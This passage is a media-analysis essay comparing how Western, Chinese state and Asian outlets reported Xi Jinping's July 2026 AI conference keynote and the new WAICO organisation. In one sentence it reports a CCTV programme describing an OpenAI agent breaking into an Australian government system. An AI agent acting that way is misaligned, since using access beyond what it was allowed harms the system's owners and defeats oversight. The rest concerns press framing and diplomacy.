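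The Wall Street Journal had the most aggressive headline, on 20 July: "China's Top AI Event Delivers Message to the U.S.: We're Coming for You". A reading list from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, includes the article and names Katrina Northrop and Raffaele Huang as its writers. The last four words of the headline are not in quotation marks, and the message is attributed to the event, not to Xi. The headline does not make clear whether "you" means the American government or American companies, but the other headlines on the list suggest companies. One from the Journal on the same day is about American AI executives' alarm over Chinese models, and one from the New York Times is about Silicon Valley looking over its shoulder. If the Journal did mean companies, it was describing the same contest over technology that, according to NPR that day, China was sidestepping.

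NBC News emphasised China's pursuit of global influence. *Xi seeks to turn China's AI boom into global influence* (2026), a summary of NBC's article by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, reports that NBC examined how China was using the conference to present AI as a global public good and itself as a reliable technology partner. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at the center, contributed to the article. It is dated 16 July. Hong Kong's RTHK had published its report on the speech by 11:09 PM that day in Washington, so NBC's article appeared either before the speech or within about an hour of it. Some journalists evidently expected a bid for influence before they heard the speech. The launch of WAICO gave them reason to, but the timing makes NBC's headline poor evidence about the speech itself.

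The New York Sun, a conservative newspaper, used the most hostile vocabulary. In the lines above its paywall, it called Xi "Communist China's president and ruling party chief" and said he was using the conference to position his country as the champion of developing countries afraid of missing out on AI. This was still one of the more accurate summaries, because Xi said that WAICO answered the call of the Global South, and he made nearly all his pledges to developing countries. The Sun also printed the line about the solo and the symphony directly under its headline.

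### Whether China can lead and cooperate at once

China's actions are stronger evidence of a bid for leadership than Xi's words. China proposed WAICO and hosts it, and Xi called it "a major move by China". His pledges, though small, put China in the role of teaching other countries.

The ambition also predates the speech. In *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, an August analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, Thome (2026) traced the conference back to a 2017 national plan. The plan aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, and recognised that standards and regulations matter for a global AI power. Thome's evidence that the pitch appeared to be working is less convincing. She cited the growth of the conference's online audience to more than two billion, but that figure comes from the organisers and dates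 from 2024, two years before Xi's appearance.

The leadership frame also appeared outside Western media. In *China wants the world to use its AI*, a column in Singapore's Straits Times, Tan (2026) presented the speech as China's boldest vision yet for global AI leadership.

The passages on the UN and consensus, which Reuters and Bloomberg left out or cut short, are some evidence against reading the speech as a bid for leadership. Near the end, Xi also said that "international consensus" should guide AI. These phrases were easy for him to say, and Chinese diplomats often use similar ones. But he didn't invent them to disguise a new bid for power. Thome noted that Xi wrote to the first conference in 2018, when far fewer people used Chinese models, that AI would require deeper cooperation among all countries.

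The effect of requiring consensus depends on which countries have to agree. In a global framework, the United States could block anything it disliked, and China could lead only as far as others let it. If only WAICO's members had to agree, the United States would have no say, because it has not joined. Xi did not explain how WAICO and the UN would divide the work, and Thome wrote in August that outsiders still knew little about the organisation.

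One passage in the speech combines leadership and cooperation. Listing China's achievements, Xi said that it had promoted a UN resolution on building AI capacity in poorer countries, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus. China led in the ordinary sense of taking the initiative, and this did not conflict with cooperation because the other members agreed. Xi did not say who would lead international cooperation on AI.

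A Chinese bid to lead in AI conflicts with Xi's opposition to a solo performance by one country only if leading means dominating, as it more or less does in Semafor's phrase "new AI world order". Nothing Xi said in Shanghai suggests that China plans to dominate AI, though a government with such a plan would be unlikely to announce it. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, doubted that Beijing would keep its promises of diversity and equality when they conflicted with its political preferences. For example, she found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build a language model on its own data so as to depend less on Chinese ones. Costigan also pointed out that Xi's lines about respecting other cultures were not intended for Washington and carry more weight in countries without leading AI laboratories.

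Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, suggested in the same forum that China needs some cooperation to lead. She read Xi's attention to AI risks as recognition that credible global leadership requires engaging with concerns other countries share, as well as showing what Chinese models can do. Two months later, *US-China AI race* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, described the US and Chinese governments as competing over models, chips and supply chains while exploring ways to manage the risks.

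Specialists were cautious about whether other countries would follow China's lead. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University told DW that China's biggest structural disadvantage is a lack of trust among Global North countries, and he expected overlapping technological networks rather than a single global one. Schaefer called WAICO a bid to compete with the United States on AI governance and thought the offer to developing countries was more attractive than most. But she wrote that China's earlier attempts to set up organisations for governing technology had not been particularly successful, and that she would not believe this one was gaining real traction until a broader range of countries joined.

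## How Chinese state media presented the speech

Chinese state media stayed closer to Xi's words than Reuters or Semafor did. They repeated whole sentences of the speech, sometimes without quotation marks, and their English coverage rarely suggested why he said them. They mainly added the claim that the world had listened to Xi's proposals and agreed. Some of the evidence for this was solid, since 29 governments had signed up to WAICO. Much of the rest came from people who work with Chinese institutions or from unnamed observers.

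### The first day

On 14 July, three days before the speech, People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published a commentary that already used the speech's vocabulary. Under the byline Huan Yu Ping (2026), it urged countries to discard "the narrow thinking of zero-sum games" and join hands in building a fair and inclusive system of AI governance. The wording of that second appeal is nearly the same as the title of Xi's speech.

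Xinhua's *Xi delivers keynote speech at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), which People's Daily Online posted at 10:17 AM on the day of the speech, is a single sentence. It gives the event and the city but nothing Xi said. Xinhua had also announced the WAICO signing the evening before in a one-sentence Chinese flash, *世界人工智能合作组织协定签署仪式举行* (2026). Notices like these probably let editors record an event at once and leave its content to a later, approved text.

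Xinhua reported the content of the speech at 1:47 PM in *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), two hours after AFP's report and nine minutes after AP's first version. The article gave each observation a short paragraph and left out WAICO, the pledges and the line about the solo performance.

Xinhua also merged the two requests in Xi's second observation into one sentence, which shifted the emphasis toward the complaint about national security. The sentence begins "Stressing the need to ensure that AI is always under human control" and then presents the complaint as what Xi urged. Xinhua may only have been shortening the text, but Global Times, a tabloid that belongs to People's Daily, printed the same sentence that night, along with most of the rest of the summary. State outlets share agency copy much as Fortune and PBS do.

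### Head-of-state diplomacy

Chinese officials call foreign policy that Xi conducts in person "head-of-state diplomacy" (元首外交). The account that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted at 4:09 PM does not contain the phrase, but it is a good example of how they write about such diplomacy. It opens with a surging tide on the Huangpu River, then describes Xi posing for a group photograph with the visiting leaders and speaking after "warm applause". It ends with the banquet that he and his wife, Peng Liyuan, gave the evening before.

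The ministry summarized the visitors' speeches in one paragraph. It said Tokayev, Hun Manet, Anutin and Guterres commended China's contributions and "echoed" Xi's initiatives, then listed what "the participating leaders" had said without attributing any remark to a particular speaker. Readers can't tell whether the head of the United Nations or the prime minister of Cambodia said that China had demonstrated "the responsibility of a major country". The difference matters because praise from Cambodia would be unsurprising.

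A Xinhua commentary six days later did attribute an endorsement to Guterres. *Working together to advance AI for the positive, for good* (2026), in the copy on a Gansu provincial government site, reports that he "fully agrees with the important proposals put forward by Xi", but does not quote him. He is the only foreigner it names. It also reports approval from "many observers" and "many countries", and includes no foreign criticism.

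The last paragraph of Xinhua's article states that AI should not be a solo performance by a single country. The metaphor is Xi's, but the writer presents it as fact, without quotation marks or any mention of him. The head-of-state phrase is also missing from this article and from the 18 July coverage by Global Times and the state broadcaster CCTV. The phrase still describes how these outlets presented the event, with Xi acting and other leaders responding.

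Guterres leads an organisation in which every country has a seat, so he would naturally agree with Xi that AI should not be left to a few governments. That agreement does not show what he thinks of Xi's complaint about national security.

Chinese viewers heard more of Guterres's worries on 3 August, when Zhang Weiwei, who heads the China Institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, discussed them on the Shanghai channel Dragon TV. In a transcript, *人工智能的全球治理* (2026) ("The global governance of AI"), Zhang says the UN chief summed up the impact of AI under speed, power and truth, and feared that ours might be the last generation able to set the terms on which humans and machines coexist, a starker warning than any in the ministry's paragraph.

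### The Global Times report

Global Times published its main report, *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), at 12:12 AM on 18 July. The report opened with the solo performance line, as a Western news agency might have done. Ma and Zhang then wrote that Xi's remarks had received "positive responses from domestic and foreign enterprises and experts", and included responses from four people.

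| Person | Position | What he praised |
|---|---|---|
| Song Yang | Professor at Renmin University, Beijing | Xi's remarks and China's approach to AI |
| Luigi Gambardella | President of ChinaEU, a digital association in Brussels | China's commitment to openness |
| Xu Li | Head of SenseTime, a Shanghai AI company | Xi's remarks, which "deeply inspired" him |
| Unnamed man | BMW representative | Humanoid robots and cheap Chinese models |

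Two of the four are Chinese, and Xu, after saying he was inspired, discussed SenseTime's plans to sell more abroad. Gambardella is the only foreigner in the report who discusses the subject of the speech, and he heads an association that promotes digital ties between China and Europe. His position doesn't make him insincere, and he makes a reasonable argument that cooperation could prevent technologies, standards and markets from splitting apart.

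The man from BMW was impressed by robots he had never seen before and by how often Chinese developers update their models. His company already uses Qwen and DeepSeek, two Chinese model families. This is evidence that a large German manufacturer finds Chinese AI useful, but it doesn't show whether he or BMW supports Xi's ideas about governance.

Ma and Zhang also claimed that "many Global South countries" had responded positively, and cited the 29 WAICO signatures as proof. None of the four people they quoted comes from a developing country other than China, although dozens of officials from such countries were in Shanghai.

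The reporters mentioned criticism only once, and dismissed it without explaining the reasons for it. They wrote that some Western outlets "keep smearing" China's progress, and gave the example of The Economist, which had called Chinese open-source AI a "trap" and embracing China "risky". They then quoted Song's reply, which they described as "debunking", that Chinese AI development had always put people first and had accumulated many replicable experiences. Song did not address security, data or future licence terms, which a company deciding whether to depend on Chinese models would want to know about.

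### The editorial and the press release

Global Times' editorial of the same day, *Facing the questions of the AI era, the world looks to China* (2026), makes a stronger claim with less evidence. It says the applause in the hall "testifies to the world's embrace" of Chinese wisdom and Chinese solutions, but an invited audience applauding a head of state is poor evidence of what the world thinks. The editorial quotes no foreigners. It mentions that John Hopcroft, an American winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, gave a speech at the conference, but it presents his attendance as an endorsement without reporting what he said.

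The Global Times editorial specified the old injustices behind Xi's phrase "new historical injustice", which the speech had left unstated. It wrote that Western industrialisation had brought colonial expansion, the plunder of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and eventually world wars. On this reading, Xi was comparing current American technology policy to the past conduct of Western powers.

Global Times also wrote that China treats AI technology as a "public good", and then praised DeepSeek and other open models. Reuters had inferred the same connection between public goods and open models from the speech, so the editorial is decent evidence that Reuters understood the Chinese position correctly.

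Foreign readers could find this editorial without visiting a Chinese site. Global Times distributed it through PR Newswire, a paid press release service, and the Australian Associated Press (AAP) published the release on its website. AAP had also run AP's report on the speech, so readers searching its site could find both the news report and the Chinese newspaper's editorial. The editorial's headline begins with "Global Times:", which helps readers identify the source, and a note at the bottom of the page states that AAP had no part in creating the release.

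The Indonesian news site Tirto carried another PR Newswire release, Global Times' *300 plus AI products set to make their global debuts at WAIC* (2026), dated the day the conference opened. Xinhua's *Sharing Innovation* (2026), a commentary from the same day that appeared on the site of the broadcaster Okto, argued that AI advances through "openness, not isolation". None of these postings shows that a foreign editor agreed with the text, or even read it closely, so a count of foreign coverage of the speech should exclude them.

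### Where the foreign praise came from

State radio had a round-up of the foreign press online by 4:28 PM on 17 July. *全球媒体聚焦｜外媒：全球AI治理在上海开启新纪元* (2026) covers the WAICO signing and draws on three outlets, from Azerbaijan, Brazil and Russia. Its headline attributes to foreign media the claim that global AI governance had opened a new era in Shanghai, and the phrase "new era" comes from the Azerbaijani report. The Russian story, from Interfax, quotes Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the Kremlin administration, who welcomed the end of the unipolar order. Oreshkin had signed the agreement for Russia the day before, so Chinese listeners were hearing praise for WAICO from one of its founders under a headline about foreign media.

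On 19 July, *World AI Conference* (Wu, 2026), from the English-language state broadcaster CGTN, reported that international participants at the conference welcomed the organisation. Four days later, the foreign commentator in CCTV Finance's *“China’s Proposal” Opens a New Chapter in Global AI Development and Governance* (2026) was Nicholas Dirks, president of the New York Academy of Sciences and co-chair of the advisory board of an AI governance centre at Fudan University. He made the fairly neutral comment that communication should aim at consensus on certain issues, such as principles for using AI.

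China Daily, an English-language state newspaper, ran a story on 23 July under the headline *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide* (Yang, 2026). One of its two experts teaches at Fudan University, and the other, Hernán Borisonik of Argentina's National University of San Martín, was a visiting scholar there. Borisonik went beyond the praise in the headline, arguing that technical barriers lead countries to duplicate work and make it harder to deal with shared risks such as biased algorithms.

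The two Fudan cases show that someone described as an "expert" or "global guest" is not necessarily an outsider. They may not be typical, because Fudan republished these stories on its own sites, and a university naturally collects coverage of its own people. Other reaction stories may have featured foreigners with no tie to Fudan.

The 18 July episode of CCTV's current affairs programme *Topics in Focus* had no foreign speakers. The transcript, CCTV News' *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), has four speakers: two from Chinese universities, one from a government research academy and one from the state planning commission. The narrator nonetheless reports "strong responses both domestically and internationally". One of the academics, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, said that many accounts in Europe and the United States portray China and the United States as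 direct competitors, and that the speech had made clear that China develops AI for everyone's benefit. That is an accurate description of how Reuters and Bloomberg framed their reports, but a statement of good intentions does not show that the two countries are not competing.

### The guests and signatures were real

Other sources confirm facts that support the state media's version. *Beijing Offers Countries of the Global South an Alternative* (2026), by Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, lists the same four guests as the Chinese Foreign Ministry and mentions representatives of more than 100 countries and international organisations. Ukraine had no motive to exaggerate the success of a conference where Russia helped found a new institution. The Bulgarian news agency BTA (2026) published AP photographs of Guterres posing with Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi and the other signatories.

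Those signatories were fairly senior. CCTV's Chinese text, which the technology site TMTPost carried on the evening of 16 July, names deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, as well as Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs. CCTV News's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reported that Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania on 31 July. These eight brought the number of signatory countries to at least 37.

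State media also reported reactions from the people Xi was mainly addressing, whereas AP and Reuters had both relied on the consultant George Chen. President Tokayev told the conference that China's open-source work had created new opportunities for countries around the world. He may have been being polite to his host, but his country has to choose its AI suppliers, so his opinion is at least as relevant as a consultant's.

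The signatures aren't evidence of agreement with the speech, because the first 29 countries signed the day before Xi gave it. A government might join WAICO for training places or cheap models and have no view on who overstretches the concept of national security. The 37 countries are also less than a fifth of the UN's 193 members, well short of "the world".

### What commentators added in Chinese

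Western reporters had inferred a bid for leadership that Xi did not state, but some Chinese commentators stated it openly. On 23 July a state-run portal published a commentary by Hao (2026) headlined *中国正引领构建AI全球新秩序*, or "China is leading the building of a new global AI order", which is very similar to Reuters' headline from six days earlier.

Mao (2026), in *创新谈丨人工智能全球治理新的里程碑*, a column for the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called China a front-runner in AI that is now deeply involved in shaping international rules rather than passively accepting them. Mao argued that a new organisation was needed because, as of 2025, 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, had almost no part in discussions of AI governance. The column described WAICO as an institutional channel through which Chinese technology can empower those countries.

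Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China described much the same function in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, calling WAICO "a pathway for pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack". A stack is the set of chips, models and software that an AI application runs on. Mao and Schaefer both expect WAICO to spread Chinese technology, a role Xi's speech did not mention, but they disagree about whether this would benefit the countries that adopt it or make them dependent on China.

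Chinese state media also repeatedly presented China as speaking from within the developing world. Lu's (2026) commentary in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily, *中国为什么倡议成立世界人工智能合作组织？*, described WAICO as the initiative of a Global South country that had advanced through its own hard work. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina thought China's economic power was making this claim harder to sustain.

A widely read foreign affairs commentator with the pen name Niu Tanqin made the bluntest comparison with the United States. In *同一天，中国在做加法，美国在做减法* ("On the same day, China is adding and America is subtracting"), Niu (2026) contrasted the WAICO signing with a television address in which Trump accused China of interfering in the 2020 election. The two events fell on the same date only in each country's local time. When Trump spoke, it was already the morning of Xi's speech in Shanghai.

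Niu quoted Xi's remarks on national security and historical injustice and added that they were presumably aimed at someone. AP later made the same inference in a headline saying that Xi "chides" the United States. Southcn, the news site of Guangdong's state-owned press group, republished Niu's column, so this reading was evidently acceptable in Chinese official media.

The column also shows how criticism can turn into praise. Niu reported that a Westerner had "marvelled" that this was the playbook of the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, moved from concrete to code, with capacity building as a way of setting standards. An analyst in Washington could make the same point as a warning. Niu did not name the speaker or link to the remark, so readers had only his word that it was admiring.

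### Yuyuan Tantian and "another order"

The CCTV-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian, whose phrase "another order" Reuters had quoted, also wrote of an "AI Iron Curtain" in its commentary on the eve of the speech. Both phrases are much harsher than anything Xi said in Shanghai.

Yuyuan Tantian (2026), in the translation edited by Sinocism, begins gently with a maxim that plays on a line of Mencius, "Benefit others in order to strengthen yourself". It attributes the maxim to conversations with insiders at ministries, research institutions and internet companies. Xi spoke of providing public goods but did not mention this motive. The commentary then describes Americans in the AI industry who visit China, go home and write long posts beginning "I just returned from China". It uses their surprise at what they saw as its first evidence of Chinese strength, so even this sharper account relies on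 foreign admiration.

"Another order" does not fit easily with the consensus that Global Times was celebrating two days later, because there would be no need for a second order if everyone agreed with China. The phrase could also mean organising the same world differently and giving more countries a say, which is close to what Xi proposed. An iron curtain is harder to interpret so mildly, because it implies two camps and a government that wants to keep them apart.

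Only some of the evidence suggests that Beijing talks of symphonies to foreigners and iron curtains to its own public. Yuyuan Tantian writes in Chinese, and Gao (2026) urged China to say no to American "AI bullying" in *要对美国“人工智能霸凌”说“不”*, an interview on the Chinese site Guancha on the morning of the speech.

But state media used harsh language in English as well. The day before the speech, the English pages of Science and Technology Daily carried *Who Is the Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (Tang, 2026), which accused the United States of "masquerading as a 'superhero'". The day after the speech, the newspaper's print edition carried *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (Liang and Hu, 2026). Both articles were replies to Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who had described the United States as AI's superhero and China as its supervillain.

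Sharp material made for Chinese viewers also spreads abroad. The Star's *China's state media turns to social media and AI* (2026) describes a short CCTV video about the Iran war that went viral in China. An X user then added English subtitles, and the clip drew more than a million views within days.

"Iron curtain" was also an established phrase in appeals to Washington, where it meant a barrier that the United States could still decide not to build. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a People's Daily commentary used the phrase and called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States, as Tian reported in *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, used both phrases together in a Newsweek interview at the end of September, according to *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*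 (2026).

The sharper line therefore weakens the claim that everyone agrees. It names the country that the official texts leave unnamed, but it doesn't expose a secret policy. The tone also changed with US-China relations. On 1 October, after Xi had visited Washington, Yuyuan Tantian's *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), which CCTV News carried, argued for picking the "low-hanging fruit" of US-China cooperation on AI. It called for the two governments to agree on what counts as a major risk and on which incidents they must report to each other.

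The account repeated one demand from July, warning that few countries would accept global standards if the United States led the writing of them without Chinese participation. CCTV's own programme four days later, *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), was similarly mixed. It called the new channel for AI incidents an important breakthrough, then dwelt on an American military chatbot that had misidentified a ship's cargo and an OpenAI agent that had broken into an Australian government system.

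### What this says about opinion in China

Readers can infer very little about Chinese public opinion from the lack of criticism in state media. The Party controls these outlets, and their journalists could not have published an article arguing that Xi's speech was vague or that WAICO was a poor use of money, regardless of whether the public was enthusiastic, hostile or bored.

The controls reach well beyond newspapers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recounted how a live microphone picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Chinese authorities asked media platforms to withdraw the footage and moved quickly to suppress discussion of it on Chinese social media. If officials respond this way to a stray remark, few people will risk mocking a keynote speech. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) added that political requirements increasingly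 shape the design of Chinese AI systems, so asking a Chinese chatbot would not get around these controls.

Official Chinese media also judge accuracy by their own standard. Lingua Sinica's *AI for Human Propaganda*, a newsletter from the China Media Project, which studies Chinese journalism, covered a July media forum in Zhengzhou and concluded that "authenticity" there was fundamentally about positivity. A story made up entirely of praise has no obvious flaw by that standard.

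None of this shows that Chinese people privately disagreed with Xi. Many may have been proud of the conference, and some of the scholars who praised the speech have worked on these questions for years. At the end of July, Xue Lan gave People's Daily a long interview, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology, about the dangers of AI and China's responsibility for dealing with them. Expressing worry about the technology was allowed, since Xi had done so himself.

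Commentators in China had to express doubts about the new organisation more carefully. On the evening of the speech, the commercial site Huxiu published *从人工智能"时代之问"到29国签署协定，全球AI治理要防的不只是机器失控*, a commentary by the blogger Zhanmo Tianmo (2026). It supported WAICO and then listed the tests the organisation still had to pass: representing developing countries widely enough, avoiding new technical barriers, complementing the UN and turning documents into actual projects. The first test was much the same as Schaefer's.

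## Coverage in Hong Kong, Singapore, Japan and Taiwan

Reporters in Hong Kong, Singapore and Japan led with Xi's remarks on developing countries. The South China Morning Post put his warning about "new historical injustices" in a headline, and the Straits Times stressed fair access to AI. Nikkei Asia, the English-language publication of Japan's business newspaper Nikkei, began with his call for developing countries to cooperate. TaiwanPlus, an English-language channel in Taiwan, presented the speech as a challenge to the United States, much as Reuters had. Japan and Singapore had signed the US-led Pax Silica declaration in December 2025 and also trade heavily with China, so their readers had an interest in both American and Chinese plans.

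### The South China Morning Post's three accounts

The South China Morning Post opened its live page at 10:01 AM and last updated it at 11:12, more than two and a half hours before Xinhua published its English summary. The newspaper therefore probably used its own translation from the Chinese for "one country", the phrase in both of the page's headlines.

Its main report, Ma's (2026) *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, followed at 3:25 PM. Ma began with the Global South, and in the next sentence turned to the television address in which Trump had accused China of the "largest compromise of election data in history". The commentator Niu Tanqin had used the timing of the two speeches to praise China. Ma drew no lesson from the timing, but wrote that Xi's speech came "shortly after" Trump's attack, which could make it sound like a reply. It almost certainly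 wasn't, because Xi's staff would have finished the text before Trump went on air.

Ma also contrasted Xi's appeal for openness with American export controls and corporate blacklists. Ma described Xi's attendance as a sign that Beijing intends to lead global AI governance, without attributing this view to anyone.

The South China Morning Post's editorial the next morning, *China’s vision for global AI governance is inclusive* (2026), was much warmer. It contrasted China's open-source approach with a "closed-source US model" and said that some developing countries fear missing out on AI because they lack electricity, computing power and training. It said China was "projecting itself to meet these needs". Of these, Xi made a specific promise only on training, offering 5,000 places over five years.

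The newspaper, which describes itself in *Our Company* as Hong Kong's English-language newspaper of record, belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Chen (2026) reported in *From CXMT to Zhipu AI, Alibaba’s strategic investments are paying off* that Alibaba paid about US$800 million for around 36 per cent of Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3. Alibaba therefore stands to gain if other countries adopt Chinese open models. This is a reason to treat the editorial's praise with some care, but it is not evidence that Alibaba influenced it.

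### Regional diplomacy

DW and the Straits Times mentioned Prime Ministers Hun Manet of Cambodia and Anutin Charnvirakul of Thailand only as guests. Nikkei explained that it was unusual to see them at the same event because their countries had clashed along their border late in 2025 and relations were still fragile. It added that Chinese state media had presented Beijing's contact with the two leaders as part of China's effort to help settle the dispute (*Xi dabbles in “AI diplomacy” at Shanghai forum with Thai, Cambodian PMs*, 2026, republished by the technology site KrASIA).

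The conference was therefore useful to China for reasons that had little to do with AI or Washington. It also gave the two prime ministers a reason to attend whatever they thought of Xi's ideas, so their attendance is weak evidence that they supported those ideas. Nikkei did not quote either of them, and it reported no meeting between them and no progress on the border.

Nikkei's coverage of the keynote also cited a remark Xi made in April 2025 to the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership. He said China should "seize this critical moment and win superiority" by mastering core technologies such as advanced chips and basic software. Xi did not speak of superiority in Shanghai. He did call for helping developing countries at the Politburo session too, so that message was not only for foreigners. Still, the Politburo remark is better evidence of a competitive aim than anything in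 the keynote.

In The Straits Times, *Chinese President Xi Jinping urges equitable development at Shanghai AI forum* (Lim and Lim, 2026) quoted the line about the solo and the symphony together with the proverb about a single string. It introduced both as remarks about WAICO, which is how Xi used them, whereas AP's placement had made the solo and symphony line read like a reply to Washington.

Lim and Lim made one clear mistake in calling WAICO a "non-governmental organisation". Governments founded it, and the same sentence lists Brazil, Indonesia and Laos among the founding members. The error matters because a non-governmental organisation would have much less standing to coordinate rules among states.

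The AI-generated summary that The Straits Times placed above the article also introduced a small distortion. One of its points gives WAICO's purpose as "to lead global AI governance", but the reporters had written that China was seeking to position itself as a leader, which is a judgement about China's motives. The newspaper's own summary line gives WAICO's purpose as promoting global governance.

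The Straits Times paid more attention than AP to the countries that will buy or adopt AI. George Chen, the consultant at The Asia Group, told the newspaper that China and the United States are competing over which models other countries use. He wondered whether governments would choose affordable open systems such as DeepSeek or closed American ones that "require repeated upgrades tied to American providers". For a country that can't build its own advanced models, this is a more practical question than who leads the world. The wording favours the Chinese option, though, since it mentions a drawback of depending on American companies but none of depending on Chinese ones.

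### What these outlets took from others

George Chen, whom AP and Reuters had also quoted, gave Nikkei and the Straits Times almost identical comments. In both, he said that Beijing uses the conference to deliver key messages on cooperation, safety and "what officials now call 'AI diplomacy'". He may well have sent both newsrooms the same written comment. The phrase "AI diplomacy" in Nikkei's headline therefore seems to come from Chen, a consultant at an American firm, who was repeating a term used by officials he did not name. AP, Reuters, Nikkei and the Straits Times seem to agree about what China wanted from the conference partly because they all quoted him.

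Nikkei probably used agency copy as well. It reported that Xi had pledged to ensure "equal access to AI capacity building" for developing countries. That phrase isn't in Xi's official text, but Vaid, who credited Reuters and AFP, wrote nearly the same sentence for DW.

TaiwanPlus borrowed the most from Reuters. Besides the line about Pax Silica, its reporter repeated two of the agency's interpretations, that Xi cast Beijing as the champion of a new global AI order and that he framed open-source models as a public good. The report didn't credit Reuters for either, so viewers could not tell from it that these were a news agency's interpretations.

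The channel also quoted its own sources. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, said that many of the most advanced open models come from China, and that the United States would be very concerned if those models acquired advanced cyber capabilities. Li Tianyi, an exhibitor in Shanghai, was franker than the people Global Times quoted, saying Chinese companies were "definitely a bit behind" on large models but could catch up within a few years.

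The channel's report did not mention Taiwan or discuss what a Chinese-led AI organisation might mean for an island that Beijing claims as its territory. Johanna Costigan gave some of this context in her comments for DigiChina on Taiwan's own language model. Its developers are using Taiwanese government data, the languages of Taiwan's ethnic minorities and traditional Chinese characters, which mainland China has replaced with simplified ones.

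### What "historical injustice" meant

The phrase in the South China Morning Post's headline comes from the end of Xi's fourth observation. In the official English text, Xi said that countries must help the Global South build AI capacity to narrow digital divides, promote sustainable development and "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". He did not say who might cause the injustice, and the Chinese word he used, *bugong*, can also mean unfairness.

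Chinese editors evidently thought the sentence important. It is the only one that Xinhua quoted directly in its English summary of the four observations.

Chinese diplomats had used the phrase before, mostly in connection with Africa. In 2023, Zhou reported in the South China Morning Post article *China says UN Security Council should give smaller nations a greater say* that Wang Yi, then China's foreign policy chief, wanted the council reformed to redress "historical injustices" against Africa. In August 2024, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the injustice "systemic and structural" and said it extended to science and technology. In January 2025, in remarks published by China's State Council, Wang blamed it on colonialism, power politics and hegemonism, a word Chinese officials often use about the United States. A month later, the ministry applied the phrase to developing countries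 more generally and objected to a few countries taking the fruits of development.

African diplomats in Shanghai would probably have recognised the phrase. To them, "new" would suggest that AI could repeat what foreign powers had already done to their countries. The Global Times made the same connection when it wrote about colonial plunder in its editorial.

Reuters gave a milder explanation. Chen, Hall and Baptista wrote that the injustices would come "from unequal access to the technology". This fairly summarizes a sentence about capacity and digital divides, but it leaves out the accusation that the phrase had carried in earlier Chinese statements. AP was vaguer in the copy that Fortune (2026) ran, writing that closer partnerships could help prevent "historical injustice in AI" without saying in that sentence who would suffer.

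CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026), an explainer published on 23 July, reported some analysts' view that the warning draws on a long-standing Chinese narrative about the consequences of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. That narrative is more than a century old. The British website openDemocracy described how the reformer Liang Qichao, exiled in Japan in 1898 after a failed attempt to modernise the Qing empire, imagined China as a future superpower to convince its people that science and technology were important. Chinese science fiction has returned to the theme ever since.

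The speech gives some support to CNA's analysts. Near the start, Xi named the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and the first two belong to the period when China fell behind. But he described all three as advances that had transformed society, and did not say that China had missed any of them. The analysts' explanation of where the idea came from is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the text.

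It also differs from the African usage, because a country can fall behind through its own mistakes, whereas an injustice usually has a perpetrator. Xi's sentence allows both readings, so an official in Beijing could take it as a lesson about keeping up with technology, and one in Nairobi as a complaint about the West.

DW's photo caption mistakenly presented China itself as the possible victim. The caption appeared on the day of the speech, so the mistake can't have come from CNA's explainer.

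| Source | Wording | Who would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Official English text | "new historical injustice" | Global South countries |
| AP, in Fortune | "historical injustice" | Not specified |
| Reuters | "new historical injustices" | People or countries with unequal access |
| South China Morning Post | "new historical injustices" | The Global South, by implication |
| Straits Times | "new historical injustice" | Global South countries |
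| Nikkei Asia | "new historical injustices" | Developing countries |
| TaiwanPlus | "new historical injustice" | Global South countries |
| DW, article | "new historical injustices" | Developing countries |
| DW, caption | "new historical injustices" | China |

The difference between singular and plural is unimportant, because Chinese nouns usually have the same form for both.

The text of Xi's speech supports reading his warning as one about developing countries. China's own experience may explain why he found the idea persuasive, but he did not present China as the likely victim. One possible defence of DW's caption is that Chinese officials describe their country as part of the Global South, so a warning on behalf of the Global South might include China. But in Xi's sentence the Global South receives help, and in the pledges that follow China provides it. Xi came closest to complaining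 on China's behalf in his second observation, when he objected to countries overstretching national security, but he did not connect that objection with historical injustice.

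## Which reports covered Xi's warning about AI risk

In his second observation, Xi spent four sentences on the risks of AI itself before objecting, in the last sentence, to overstretching national security. He asked countries to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks", to set up early warning and emergency response systems, and to ensure that AI is "always under human control". Reuters called these his clearest remarks to date on AI safety. The AP report that Fortune ran left them out and put the objection about national security in its opening paragraph.

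### How much of the passage each outlet kept

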